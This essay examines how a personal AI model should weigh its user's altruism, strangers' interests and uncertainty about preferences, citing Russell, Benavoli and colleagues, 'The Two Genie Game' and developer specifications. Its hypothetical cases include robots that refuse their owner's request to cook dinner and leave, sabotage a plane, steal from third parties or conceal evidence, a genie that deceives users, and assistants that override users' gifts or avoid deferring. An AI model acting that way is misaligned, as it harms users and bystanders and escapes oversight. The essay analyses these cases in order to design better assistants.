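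*Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson, 2009) gives two reasons why satisfying people's preferences isn't the same as improving their welfare. People's preferences aren't always self-interested, and false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. An assistant can correct Bob's false beliefs, but that won't make him self-interested. If he learns that the woman he is giving money to is poorer than he thought, he will want to give her more, and the larger gift will reduce his own well-being more.

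In a related objection, philosophers argue that theories equating well-being with getting what one wants seem to leave no room for deliberate self-sacrifice.

### Helping people give

This doesn't mean the assistant should refuse to send the money. People often ask those who work for them to do things that don't benefit the person asking, as when a client has a solicitor draw up a will that leaves everything to charity. Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy supports having a machine do the same. Chang takes the principle to mean that disapproving of how someone weighs their personal interests against their altruistic or moral aims doesn't justify interfering.

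Chang illustrates the danger of ignoring those aims with the example of an ascetic who consumes little so that others can have more. Dworkin wrote that a preference for having less of something, on condition that others have more, is "parasitic upon external preferences" and shouldn't count. A planner who followed Dworkin would treat the ascetic's way of life as a distortion and try to make the ascetic consume more. The planner would also ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling and look for ways to make them recycle less.

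Chang cites two similar examples. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell imagine an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the money alone but enjoys pleasing an audience. They say that if that pleasure doesn't count, she shouldn't be allowed to perform. Hanemann remarks that economists who estimated the demand for fish never proposed excluding Catholics who ate it out of a sense of duty.

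Chang notes that, in theory, a planner who ignored such preferences could justify coercing people if doing so was cheap enough. The same is true of an assistant that maximises Bob's intrinsic well-being. Even if the assistant won't send Alice anything, Bob can give her the 10 units himself, which leaves him with 80. But suppose a lawyer would charge 8 units to put his savings in a trust that he can't give away. Bob would then have 82 units, so the assistant would hire the lawyer. Alice would get nothing, and Bob's total utility would be 6.11 instead of 6.23.

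An assistant that protects Bob in this way gives him a reason to lie to it. If it blocks sacrifices but pays for things he enjoys, he can claim that giving makes him happy. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that honesty is a person's best policy in an assistance game. The proof requires the robot to share that person's payoff, so it doesn't cover an assistant that maximises only Bob's intrinsic well-being when his own payoff is his total utility.

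Dworkin's argument from fairness is weaker here because he was writing about how a society divides goods among people with competing claims. Nobody else has a claim to Bob's savings in this example, and he doesn't impose his affection for Alice on anyone by giving her some of the money.

An assistant that never lets Bob make a sacrifice would also make him behave worse than he wants to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who does only what is best for himself. He may help others for their own sake when he loses nothing by it, but many people would still say he isn't altruistic enough, because by ordinary moral standards people should accept somewhat less so that others can have their fair share. Bob would act like this man every time he left a decision to the assistant.

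### When generous people end up with less

An assistant can satisfy Bob's preferences and still leave him much worse off than a selfish person with the same savings. Suppose Bob and his selfish twin each have 90 units, and their ten relatives have 30 each. Bob has a caring factor of 0.5 for each relative. If each twin has an assistant that maximises his total utility, Bob's assistant gives each relative 2.5 units and leaves Bob with 65, while his twin keeps all 90.

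One can reply that Bob prefers to have 65 units if his relatives are better off. But a person's generosity may also come from caring too little about themselves. Someone who is depressed may neglect her own welfare because she feels she isn't worth caring about.

A caring factor is only a ratio between two weights, so it can't show whether a person cares more about someone else or less about himself. Suppose Bob normally gives his own well-being a weight of 1 and his sister Alice's a weight of 0.5. During a depression, the weight on his own falls to 0.5 and the weight on hers doesn't change, so the ratio rises to 1. An assistant that relied on his choices would conclude that he had become twice as devoted to Alice, and would give her 30 units instead of 10.

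Harsanyi's idea of true preferences refers to what a person would want in a state of mind suited to rational choice, so the assistant could use it to discount preferences that came from the depression. But it would first have to find out that Bob was ill, and it couldn't learn that from his gifts alone.

Alice may also behave differently if she can rely on an assistant to keep helping her. At a caring factor of 0.5, Bob's preferred gift rises by two-thirds of a unit for every unit she loses, so if she gambles away 10 of her 30 units, the assistant sends her 16.7 instead of 10. Bob might do the same once, but after a while he would probably see what was happening and refuse, while an assistant that applied the same formula every month would keep covering two-thirds of her losses.

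### Caring a little about many people

Most people care a little about a great many strangers, but this concern hardly affects how they live because they have few opportunities to act on it. A capable assistant could find more. Suppose Bob has a caring factor of 0.01 for each of 1,000 strangers, and well-being rises in proportion to money. If he gives one stranger a unit of money, he loses 1 unit of well-being and gains only 0.01 from the stranger's benefit, so he keeps his money.

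Suppose the assistant finds a project, such as cleaning up a water supply, that brings each of the 1,000 people one unit for every unit Bob spends. Each unit spent adds 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 to his total utility through their gains and subtracts 1 through his own loss. Since this is true of every unit, the assistant spends everything he has.

The result changes if well-being is concave, so that each extra unit of money adds less well-being than the one before. The table shows how much of Bob's 90 units the assistant would spend if well-being were linear or logarithmic in money.

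| What the assistant can do | Spent if well-being is linear | Spent if well-being is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Give money to 1,000 people who have 30 units each | 0 | 0 |
| Give money to 1,000 people who have 0.5 units each | 0 | 36.4 |
| Fund the project, for 1,000 people who have 30 units each | 90 | 79.1 |

Concavity stops the assistant from spending Bob's last unit on the project, but it still leaves him with only 10.9 units. It also makes Bob more generous to very poor people, because a small amount of money helps them so much. If the assistant can find 1,000 of them and Bob cares about each one a hundredth as much as he cares about himself, he gives away 40% of his savings.

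If the caring factors are right, Bob prefers these outcomes, and he may be glad that the assistant found a way to do so much good. But no one can measure such weak concern reliably. If his true caring factor for each stranger were 0.0003, he would want to spend nothing on the project. An assistant that estimated it at 0.01 would be off by less than 0.01 but would spend 79 of his 90 units.

Evidence from low-stakes choices may not apply on this scale. In the game that Stanley and colleagues studied, most participants gave a stranger about 0.11 times as much weight as they gave themselves. If Bob had that caring factor for each of the 1,000 people, the assistant would leave him with about one unit. The participants seem unlikely to have agreed to that.

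Errors can hurt Bob even if Alice is the only person he cares about. If the assistant estimates his caring factor at 1 when it is 0.5, it gives her 30 units instead of 10. His total utility is 0.085 lower than with the gift he wanted, and lower than if he had given nothing. If the assistant instead estimates the factor at 0.25, it gives her nothing, and he loses only 0.026. He can also correct that mistake by giving her the money himself, but he may not be able to get back a gift that was too large.

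A floor limits the damage from overestimates. The next table shows how much the assistant gives away under each objective, with logarithmic well-being.

| Objective | Gift to Alice, correct estimate of 0.5 | Gift to Alice, mistaken estimate of 1 | Project for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility | 10 | 30 | 79.1 |
| Intrinsic well-being | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total utility, but Bob keeps at least 75 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

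With this floor, the mistaken estimate lowers Bob's utility by 0.006 instead of 0.085. But if his caring factor really is 1, the floor stops him from giving Alice the 30 units he wants her to have, which lowers his total utility by 0.065. The floor therefore works better as a limit on what the assistant may do without asking him. This would protect Bob from the assistant's errors and still let him approve a larger gift.

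### Asking first

Suppose the assistant thinks Bob's caring factor is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Total utility rises in direct proportion to the caring factor, so only the average matters, and the gift with the highest expected utility is 10 units. The uncertainty makes the assistant no more cautious than if it knew the factor was 0.5.

Yet a gift of 10 is certain to be wrong, because Bob wants to give nothing if his caring factor is 0 and 30 units if it is 1. Either way, he loses 0.118 compared with the gift he wants, as much well-being as he would lose if 10 of his 90 units disappeared. Asking him is worthwhile unless he would lose more than that by answering.

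An assistant that acted on a single best estimate of a person's preferences would miss the benefit of deferring to them. Benavoli and colleagues model a robot that can act, do nothing or defer to the person. If people sometimes make mistakes, the robot will never defer unless it represents its own uncertainty about their preferences. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences to learn from, a robot that used only a best estimate never deferred.

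The same paper warns against penalizing communication. A robot that has no uncertainty and is penalized for deferring will avoid supervision even when the person makes no mistakes. Bob could create this problem by giving the assistant a poor rating whenever it interrupted him about money.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge a general-purpose assistant by the standards of a good assistant rather than by how well it satisfies preferences. A good financial adviser would carry out a client's generous instruction, but would first tell the client if doing so would leave them short of money.

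### When Bob has no settled preference

Asking Bob is less simple if he hasn't decided how much Alice matters to him compared with himself. A person's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, they can't say that either is better or that the two are equally good. An ordinary utility function can't represent incomplete preferences, because it gives every option a number and any two numbers can be compared.

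Benavoli and colleagues suppose that when someone with two competing utilities has to choose, they combine the utilities with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. In Bob's case, one utility could be his own well-being and the other Alice's. If he gives his own well-being 60% of the weight on Monday, his caring factor is 0.67 and he wants to give her 18 units. If he gives it 75% on Friday, his caring factor is 0.33 and he wants to give her nothing.

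Let m be the average weight on Bob's own well-being and τ roughly the standard deviation of that weight. If a gift changes his well-being by Δ_B and Alice's by Δ_A, the chance that he chooses to make it is approximately

Φ[(m·Δ_B + (1 − m)·Δ_A) / (τ·|Δ_B − Δ_A|)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. For a gift of 10 units, Δ_B is −0.118 and Δ_A is 0.288. If m is 2/3 and τ is 0.067, Bob chooses the gift about 74% of the time. He turns it down about one time in four, although neither utility has changed. If a plan made both of them better off, he would choose it every time.

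A robot that assumes Bob has one fixed utility function will treat these reversals as mistakes. If it also relies on a single best estimate, it won't defer to him and may send Alice 10 units on a day when he would have sent nothing. Benavoli and colleagues see the same flaw in the data that developers use to align language models, because raters usually have to choose one of two answers even if they can't compare them.

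The proposed remedy is to let people say that they can't compare two options. The assistant then acts without asking only if one option is better on every utility. This rarely happens when the assistant divides money, because any gain for Alice is a loss for Bob. The rule would stop the assistant from burning a unit, but it couldn't help the assistant choose between giving 5 and giving 50.

Limits on the weight are more useful. If Bob always gives his own well-being between 60% and 75% of the weight, a gift of 18 is better than any larger gift, so the assistant can rule out the larger ones and ask him about the rest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing incomplete preferences with interval-valued utilities, which give each option a range of values.

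Even then, the way the assistant asks may affect what Bob decides. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, so Bob may form a preference only when asked. He might give more if the assistant mentions Alice's unpaid rent and less if it mentions that he would have only 72 units left, so a fair question would include both facts.

Waiting for Bob to decide isn't neutral either. The robot that Benavoli and colleagues describe takes no action when it can't rank the options, so here Bob keeps all 90 units. If Alice's rent is due on Friday, the assistant should tell him that too.

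## How should one person's assistant treat everyone else?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a robot that cares about everyone equally. Harriet comes home starving after a long day and asks her robot, Robbie, to make dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, asks her to make her own dinner, and leaves. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. Harriet may be proud of Robbie, but she will wonder why she spent so much money on it. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and the people in Somalia would get no help either.

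A human cook could refuse to go to Somalia. Russell points out that people, unlike machines, have rights that may conflict with a duty to act for others. We don't expect people to give up their lives to save strangers, but we will require robots to give up their existence. Robbie therefore has no right to its own life that could outweigh the need in Somalia, so any reason for it to stay has to come from Harriet.

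Russell suggests several remedies without working them out. Robbie could have some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. Society could compensate her when it wants Robbie's services. Robots could also coordinate, so that they don't all go to Somalia at once.

### Loyalty, compensation and coordination

Suppose an hour Robbie spends making dinner is worth 1 unit of well-being to Harriet, and the same hour of work would be worth 50 units to people in Somalia. Robbie will stay and make dinner only if it gives Harriet's well-being at least 50 times as much weight as a stranger's.

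A weight that high would affect many decisions besides dinner. In another of Russell's stories, Harriet has to meet the secretary-general on the evening of her wedding anniversary, so Robbie causes a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. Suppose the delay is worth 3 units to Harriet and makes other people worse off by 100 units in total. With a weight of 50, the plan scores 150 − 100 = 50, so Robbie delays the plane. Preventing this requires a weight below about 33, but Robbie would then also leave for Somalia, so no single weight gives the right answer in both cases.

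The two cases differ because delaying the plane harms people, while cooking dinner only fails to help them. Robbie could be very loyal when deciding how to spend its time but follow a separate rule about causing harm. Without such a rule, linking loyalty to price would make the problem worse, because the owners who paid the most would have the robots most willing to harm others.

Compensating Harriet would leave Robbie free to help strangers. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 a year and can work 3,000 hours, each worth $10 to Harriet. She will buy it if it works only for her, because she gets $30,000 worth of service. If it spends half its time helping people abroad, she gets only $15,000 worth and won't buy it. A payment of $5,000 a year, or about $3.33 for each hour abroad, would make her indifferent between buying and not buying. Society could therefore pay her much less than the $15,000 worth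 of service she gives up.

The people who most need help can't afford to pay Robbie's owner, so taxpayers or donors would have to provide the money. The amount of help would then depend on their generosity rather than on Robbie's impartiality. A government that wanted robots for long-term aid could also buy its own. Paying private owners makes most sense in an emergency, when a government needs many robots for a short time.

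Coordination works well if robots are plentiful. If there are a million of them and the work in Somalia needs 10,000 at a time, each robot has to be away for only 1% of its working hours. Harriet loses 30 hours a year, worth $300, and still buys one. But if there are only 5,000 robots, all of them will be needed all the time. Coordination then can't make robots worth buying for the first customers, though compensation might until robots become common.

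### Would people choose a considerate assistant?

Some buyers might accept worse service to avoid harming other people. *The Two Genie Game* models that choice mathematically, using a village with two genies. One genie, Westly, is rewarded in training for making villagers believe it has granted their wishes, whether or not it has. The other, Eastly, considers the harm a wish would do, and may ask questions, propose a different wish or refuse. Villagers talk about their experiences, and occasionally compare genies and switch.

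Westly is an extreme case of training on human approval and isn't meant to describe any real product. Because Westly misleads the people it serves, the villagers are not simply choosing between an obedient assistant and a considerate one.

How useful a genie seems to a villager depends on three things: the private benefit of the wish, p; the altruistic benefit, a; and an error in perception. The altruistic benefit is the harm the genie avoids, compared with doing nothing, multiplied by how much the villager cares about each kind of harm. The perceived utilities are

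Westly: p_W + a_W + M − A_W·b

Eastly: p_E + a_E − A_E·(1 − b)

Here b is how much a villager has learned about how the genie really behaves, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). M is the most Westly can exaggerate its usefulness, and A_W is how much of that exaggeration the evidence can correct. A_E is how much an uninformed villager underrates Eastly.

Some of the paper's charts use values equivalent to M = 1, A_W = 0.8, A_E = 0.3 and a private benefit that is 0.1 lower with Eastly. Let W be the average villager's altruistic gain from using Eastly instead of Westly. Eastly's perceived advantage is then

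W − 1.4 + 1.1·b

Even if the villagers know everything (b = 1), they prefer Eastly only if W is above 0.3. Of that 0.3, 0.1 makes up for the worse service and 0.2 for the exaggeration that evidence can't correct. Selfish villagers, for whom W is zero, never prefer Eastly.

In the model, villagers learn more as more of their neighbours use Eastly. The results below assume that b equals the share of villagers who use it.

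| Average altruistic gain, W | Eastly's advantage when nobody uses it | Eastly's advantage when everyone uses it | Share of users at which it becomes attractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.4 | −0.3 | never |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 36% |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0% |

When W is 1, Eastly spreads only if more than 36% of villagers already use it. Moderate altruism may therefore be enough to keep a considerate assistant in use, but not to get it started.

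The paper proves two main theorems. The first locates the tipping point under two conditions. Eastly must look worse when nobody uses it and better when everyone does, and for any share x, its advantages at x and at 1 − x must add up to at least zero. The second condition helps make a lone Eastly user more likely to convert a Westly village than a lone Westly user is to convert an Eastly village. In this example the two advantages always add up to 2W − 1.7, so W must be at least 0.85. The second theorem gives the range of community sizes in which Eastly is favoured and can take over before a shared pool of resources runs out. With W at 1, the minimum is eight people with independent information. The maximum grows only with the logarithm of the resources.

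Lean, a proof-checking program, verified the algebra and the results for finite communities, but some approximations for large communities remain assumptions. The charts show which parameter values satisfy the theorems' conditions. They don't simulate individual villagers, and neither the proofs nor the charts are evidence about how real customers behave.

The model's prediction also depends only on the average level of altruism, so it is the same for a village where everyone's altruistic gain is 1 and one where half the villagers have a gain of 2 and the rest have none. But by the formula above, the selfish half would never prefer Eastly, so it is hard to see why they would switch.

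Even a popular Eastly may not do what altruistic villagers want, because it uses its own weights for different kinds of harm. In the paper's example, the villagers say they value honesty above all, so Eastly refuses dishonest wishes but grants greedy ones. Suppose this causes 2 fewer units of harm from deceit than Westly does, but 3 more from greed. If Eastly counts only deceit, its own score improves by 2, while villagers who give each kind of harm a weight of 0.5 are worse off by 0.5. They may adopt Eastly anyway if it is much more useful to them personally, and once everyone uses it, nobody is left to compare it with, so nothing in the model would correct the mistake.

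### Should other people's claims depend on the principal?

An assistant can consider other people's interests only as far as its principal cares about them, or it can treat those people as having claims of their own. Russell calls the first kind of assistant loyal. A loyal assistant, Robbie, will never delay a plane for its principal, Harriet, if she is altruistic, but it may steal from other people's bank accounts if she is indifferent to them.

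Other people's own claims on the assistant can be built in as limits on what it may do or as a separate term in its objective. Suppose Robbie serves only Bob. Bob has 90 units of money, Alice has 30, and Robbie can secretly move money between them in either direction. The table shows the final division for a selfish Bob, for a Bob who cares about Alice only as much as most people in Stanley and colleagues' game cared about a stranger (a caring factor of 0.11), and for the generous Bob of the running example. Well-being is again logarithmic, and the separate term adds 0.6 to the weight that Bob's own concern gives Alice's well-being.

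| Robbie's design | Selfish Bob (0): Bob / Alice | Mildly caring Bob (0.11): Bob / Alice | Generous Bob (0.5): Bob / Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 120 / 0 | 108 / 12 | 80 / 40 |
| Loyal, but may not take Alice's money | 90 / 30 | 90 / 30 | 80 / 40 |
| Separate term for Alice | 75 / 45 | 70 / 50 | 57 / 63 |

The loyal Robbie robs Alice even when Bob cares about her a little. A unit of money is worth three times as much to her as to him, so his caring factor has to be at least 1/3 before Robbie leaves her money alone. Most people who care only slightly about strangers still don't steal from them, because they think stealing is wrong. A caring factor doesn't include that belief, so an assistant that had learned nothing else about Bob would behave worse than he does. Russell makes a similar point about legal loopholes. People tend not to exploit them, either because they understand the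 moral principles behind the law or because they lack the ingenuity to find them, but a capable machine would be able to find them.

The limit on taking Alice's money prevents the theft and doesn't affect the generous Bob, who wouldn't have taken her money anyway. The separate term also prevents theft in this example, but it makes Robbie give away 15 units that a selfish Bob wanted to keep, which is a small version of the Somalia problem. When Bob is generous, the term adds the designer's concern to his own, so Robbie gives away 33 units instead of 10. This is the mistake described earlier with C and λ.

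A separate term also doesn't account for who owns what. If Alice had the 90 units and a selfish Bob had the 30, his assistant Robbie would take 45 from her, because it would still aim for 75 for Bob and 45 for Alice. A limit on taking would leave her with all 90. If Bob were hostile to Alice, with a caring factor of −0.8, the term would raise the weight on her well-being only to −0.2, so Robbie would still try to harm her.

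A limit built into a robot protects other people better than punishing its owner does, because the limit doesn't depend on the chance of detection. Russell considers strict liability, under which Harriet would be responsible for anything Robbie did, as a dog's owner often is for a bite. Suppose a theft would gain her 10 units, the fine is 100 and the chance of getting caught is 20%. Its expected value is 10 − 20 = −10, so Robbie doesn't steal. But if Robbie can cut the chance of getting caught to 5%, the expected value is 10 − 5 = 5, and it steals. Russell concludes that liability would simply make Robbie careful not to leave evidence.

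Built-in limits still leave gaps, because designers can't list every way of treating people badly. Russell's loyal robot cuts in line at the supermarket whenever it can. On the way home it passes someone having a heart attack and keeps walking so that Harriet's ice cream won't melt. A rule against harming people wouldn't make the robot stop to help, because it didn't cause the heart attack.

Designers could require an assistant to help strangers when the benefit is large and its owner loses little, but cap the total time it spends on them. Without a cap, there would always be another person for Robbie to help, and the small losses could add up to all of its time. If Robbie could spend at most 2% of its 3,000 working hours a year on strangers, Harriet would lose at most 60 hours, worth $600, and would know this before she bought it. Any cap would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would let Robbie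 help the passer-by and stop it from moving to Somalia to help people there.

Like Hare, Russell could accept rules of this kind and still judge them by their consequences. He quotes John Stuart Mill's observation that sailors go to sea with their astronomical calculations already done, and a machine could likewise start with its moral rules worked out. On this view, though, the rule against stealing protects Alice only because it has good results overall. Someone who thinks she has a right to her money would want the rule kept even if breaking it would do more good.

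### Standards that fit a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the search for the right weights with standards appropriate to an AI system's social role. They argue that everyone with a stake in the matter should negotiate and agree on these standards. A system with a narrow job should meet the standards of that job, while a general-purpose assistant should meet those of a good assistant.

This gives a natural answer to the Somalia problem. A nurse stays with her patients even if people in another hospital are sicker, because caring for her patients is her job. She doesn't think their lives are worth 50 times as much as other people's, and she may not steal medicine for them from another ward. Her role determines whom she should help and what she may not do to everyone else. Robbie could likewise cook Harriet's dinner without being willing to delay a plane for her, a combination that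 no single loyalty weight allowed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to maximising everyone's combined preferences. What people say they prefer may not match their welfare or what is morally acceptable, and the best plan may be too hard to compute. They add that developers often confuse people's overall preferences with their judgements about whether an answer meets a particular standard. Harriet might prefer overall that Robbie had delayed the plane, while admitting that a good assistant wouldn't have done it. Developers who asked only which outcome she preferred would miss that judgement.

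Negotiated standards can also protect people when the market does not. Suppose ten selfish people each choose an assistant. A ruthless assistant is worth 0.3 units more to its owner than a considerate one, but leaves the other nine worse off by a total of 1 unit, shared equally. Each person does better with a ruthless assistant, whatever the others choose. But if they all choose one, each gains 0.3 and loses 1, a net loss of 0.7. They would therefore have reason to agree on a standard ruling out ruthless assistants, even though none of them would buy a considerate one on their own.

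Agreeing on how much help to give strangers would be harder, because the owners give something up and may get nothing back. The people in Somalia have a stake in where robots work, and a standard negotiated without them will ignore the people in greatest need. If they take part, they can object to a standard that keeps every robot at home, while the owners can object to one that sends too many away. The idea of a role doesn't settle how much help strangers should get, though a good assistant is easier to describe once somebody has settled it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their alternative as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for any one part of it.

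### What developers have written

The companies that make today's assistants have published their own standards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. Such documents are evidence of what developers intend, which may differ from what their models do. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. In OpenAI's tests of compliance with the Model Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s.

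Anthropic distinguishes the people Claude acts for, whom it calls principals, from those whose interests Claude should only take into account. Principals include Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and the users. Other people can't give Claude instructions, but it should still care about their well-being. For example, if Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests.

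Under this approach, third parties' interests count regardless of how the user feels about them. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. That comparison suggests a limit, but Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh possible harms against benefits, considering how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. The approach combines limits with something like a separate term, though without fixed numbers.

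Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard when it acts on its own judgement than when it follows instructions. Anthropic's example is a financial adviser who moves a client's funds into bad investments, which is worse if the client didn't ask for it. By the same reasoning, an assistant would need a stronger justification for sending Alice 10 units if it acted on its own estimate of Bob's caring factor than if Bob had asked it to.

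Anthropic lists several things Claude should pay attention to when helping users, including what the user is asking for, the deeper goals behind the request, the user's right to make decisions about their own life, and their long-term well-being. Bob's wish to help Alice can easily count as one of his deeper goals, since the list doesn't restrict these to selfish ones, but losing his savings affects his well-being. Anthropic asks Claude to balance these considerations and to care about users without being paternalistic. The list doesn't rank the considerations, so Claude has to judge how far to question a generous request.

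Respecting Alice's interests as a third party is also different from acting on Bob's affection for her. Suppose Bob asks an assistant to sell Alice his old car. Since he has 90 units and she has 30, a unit matters about three times as much to her as to him. With a caring factor of 0.5, he gains about 1.5 times what he loses by charging her a unit less. An assistant that bargained honestly for the highest price would treat Alice as Anthropic asks but get Bob a result he didn't want. If it gave her a discount out of its own concern for her, it would represent her interests at his expense, and the discount might be bigger than he would give. Before it names a price, it should ask Bob whether he wants to bargain hard with his sister.
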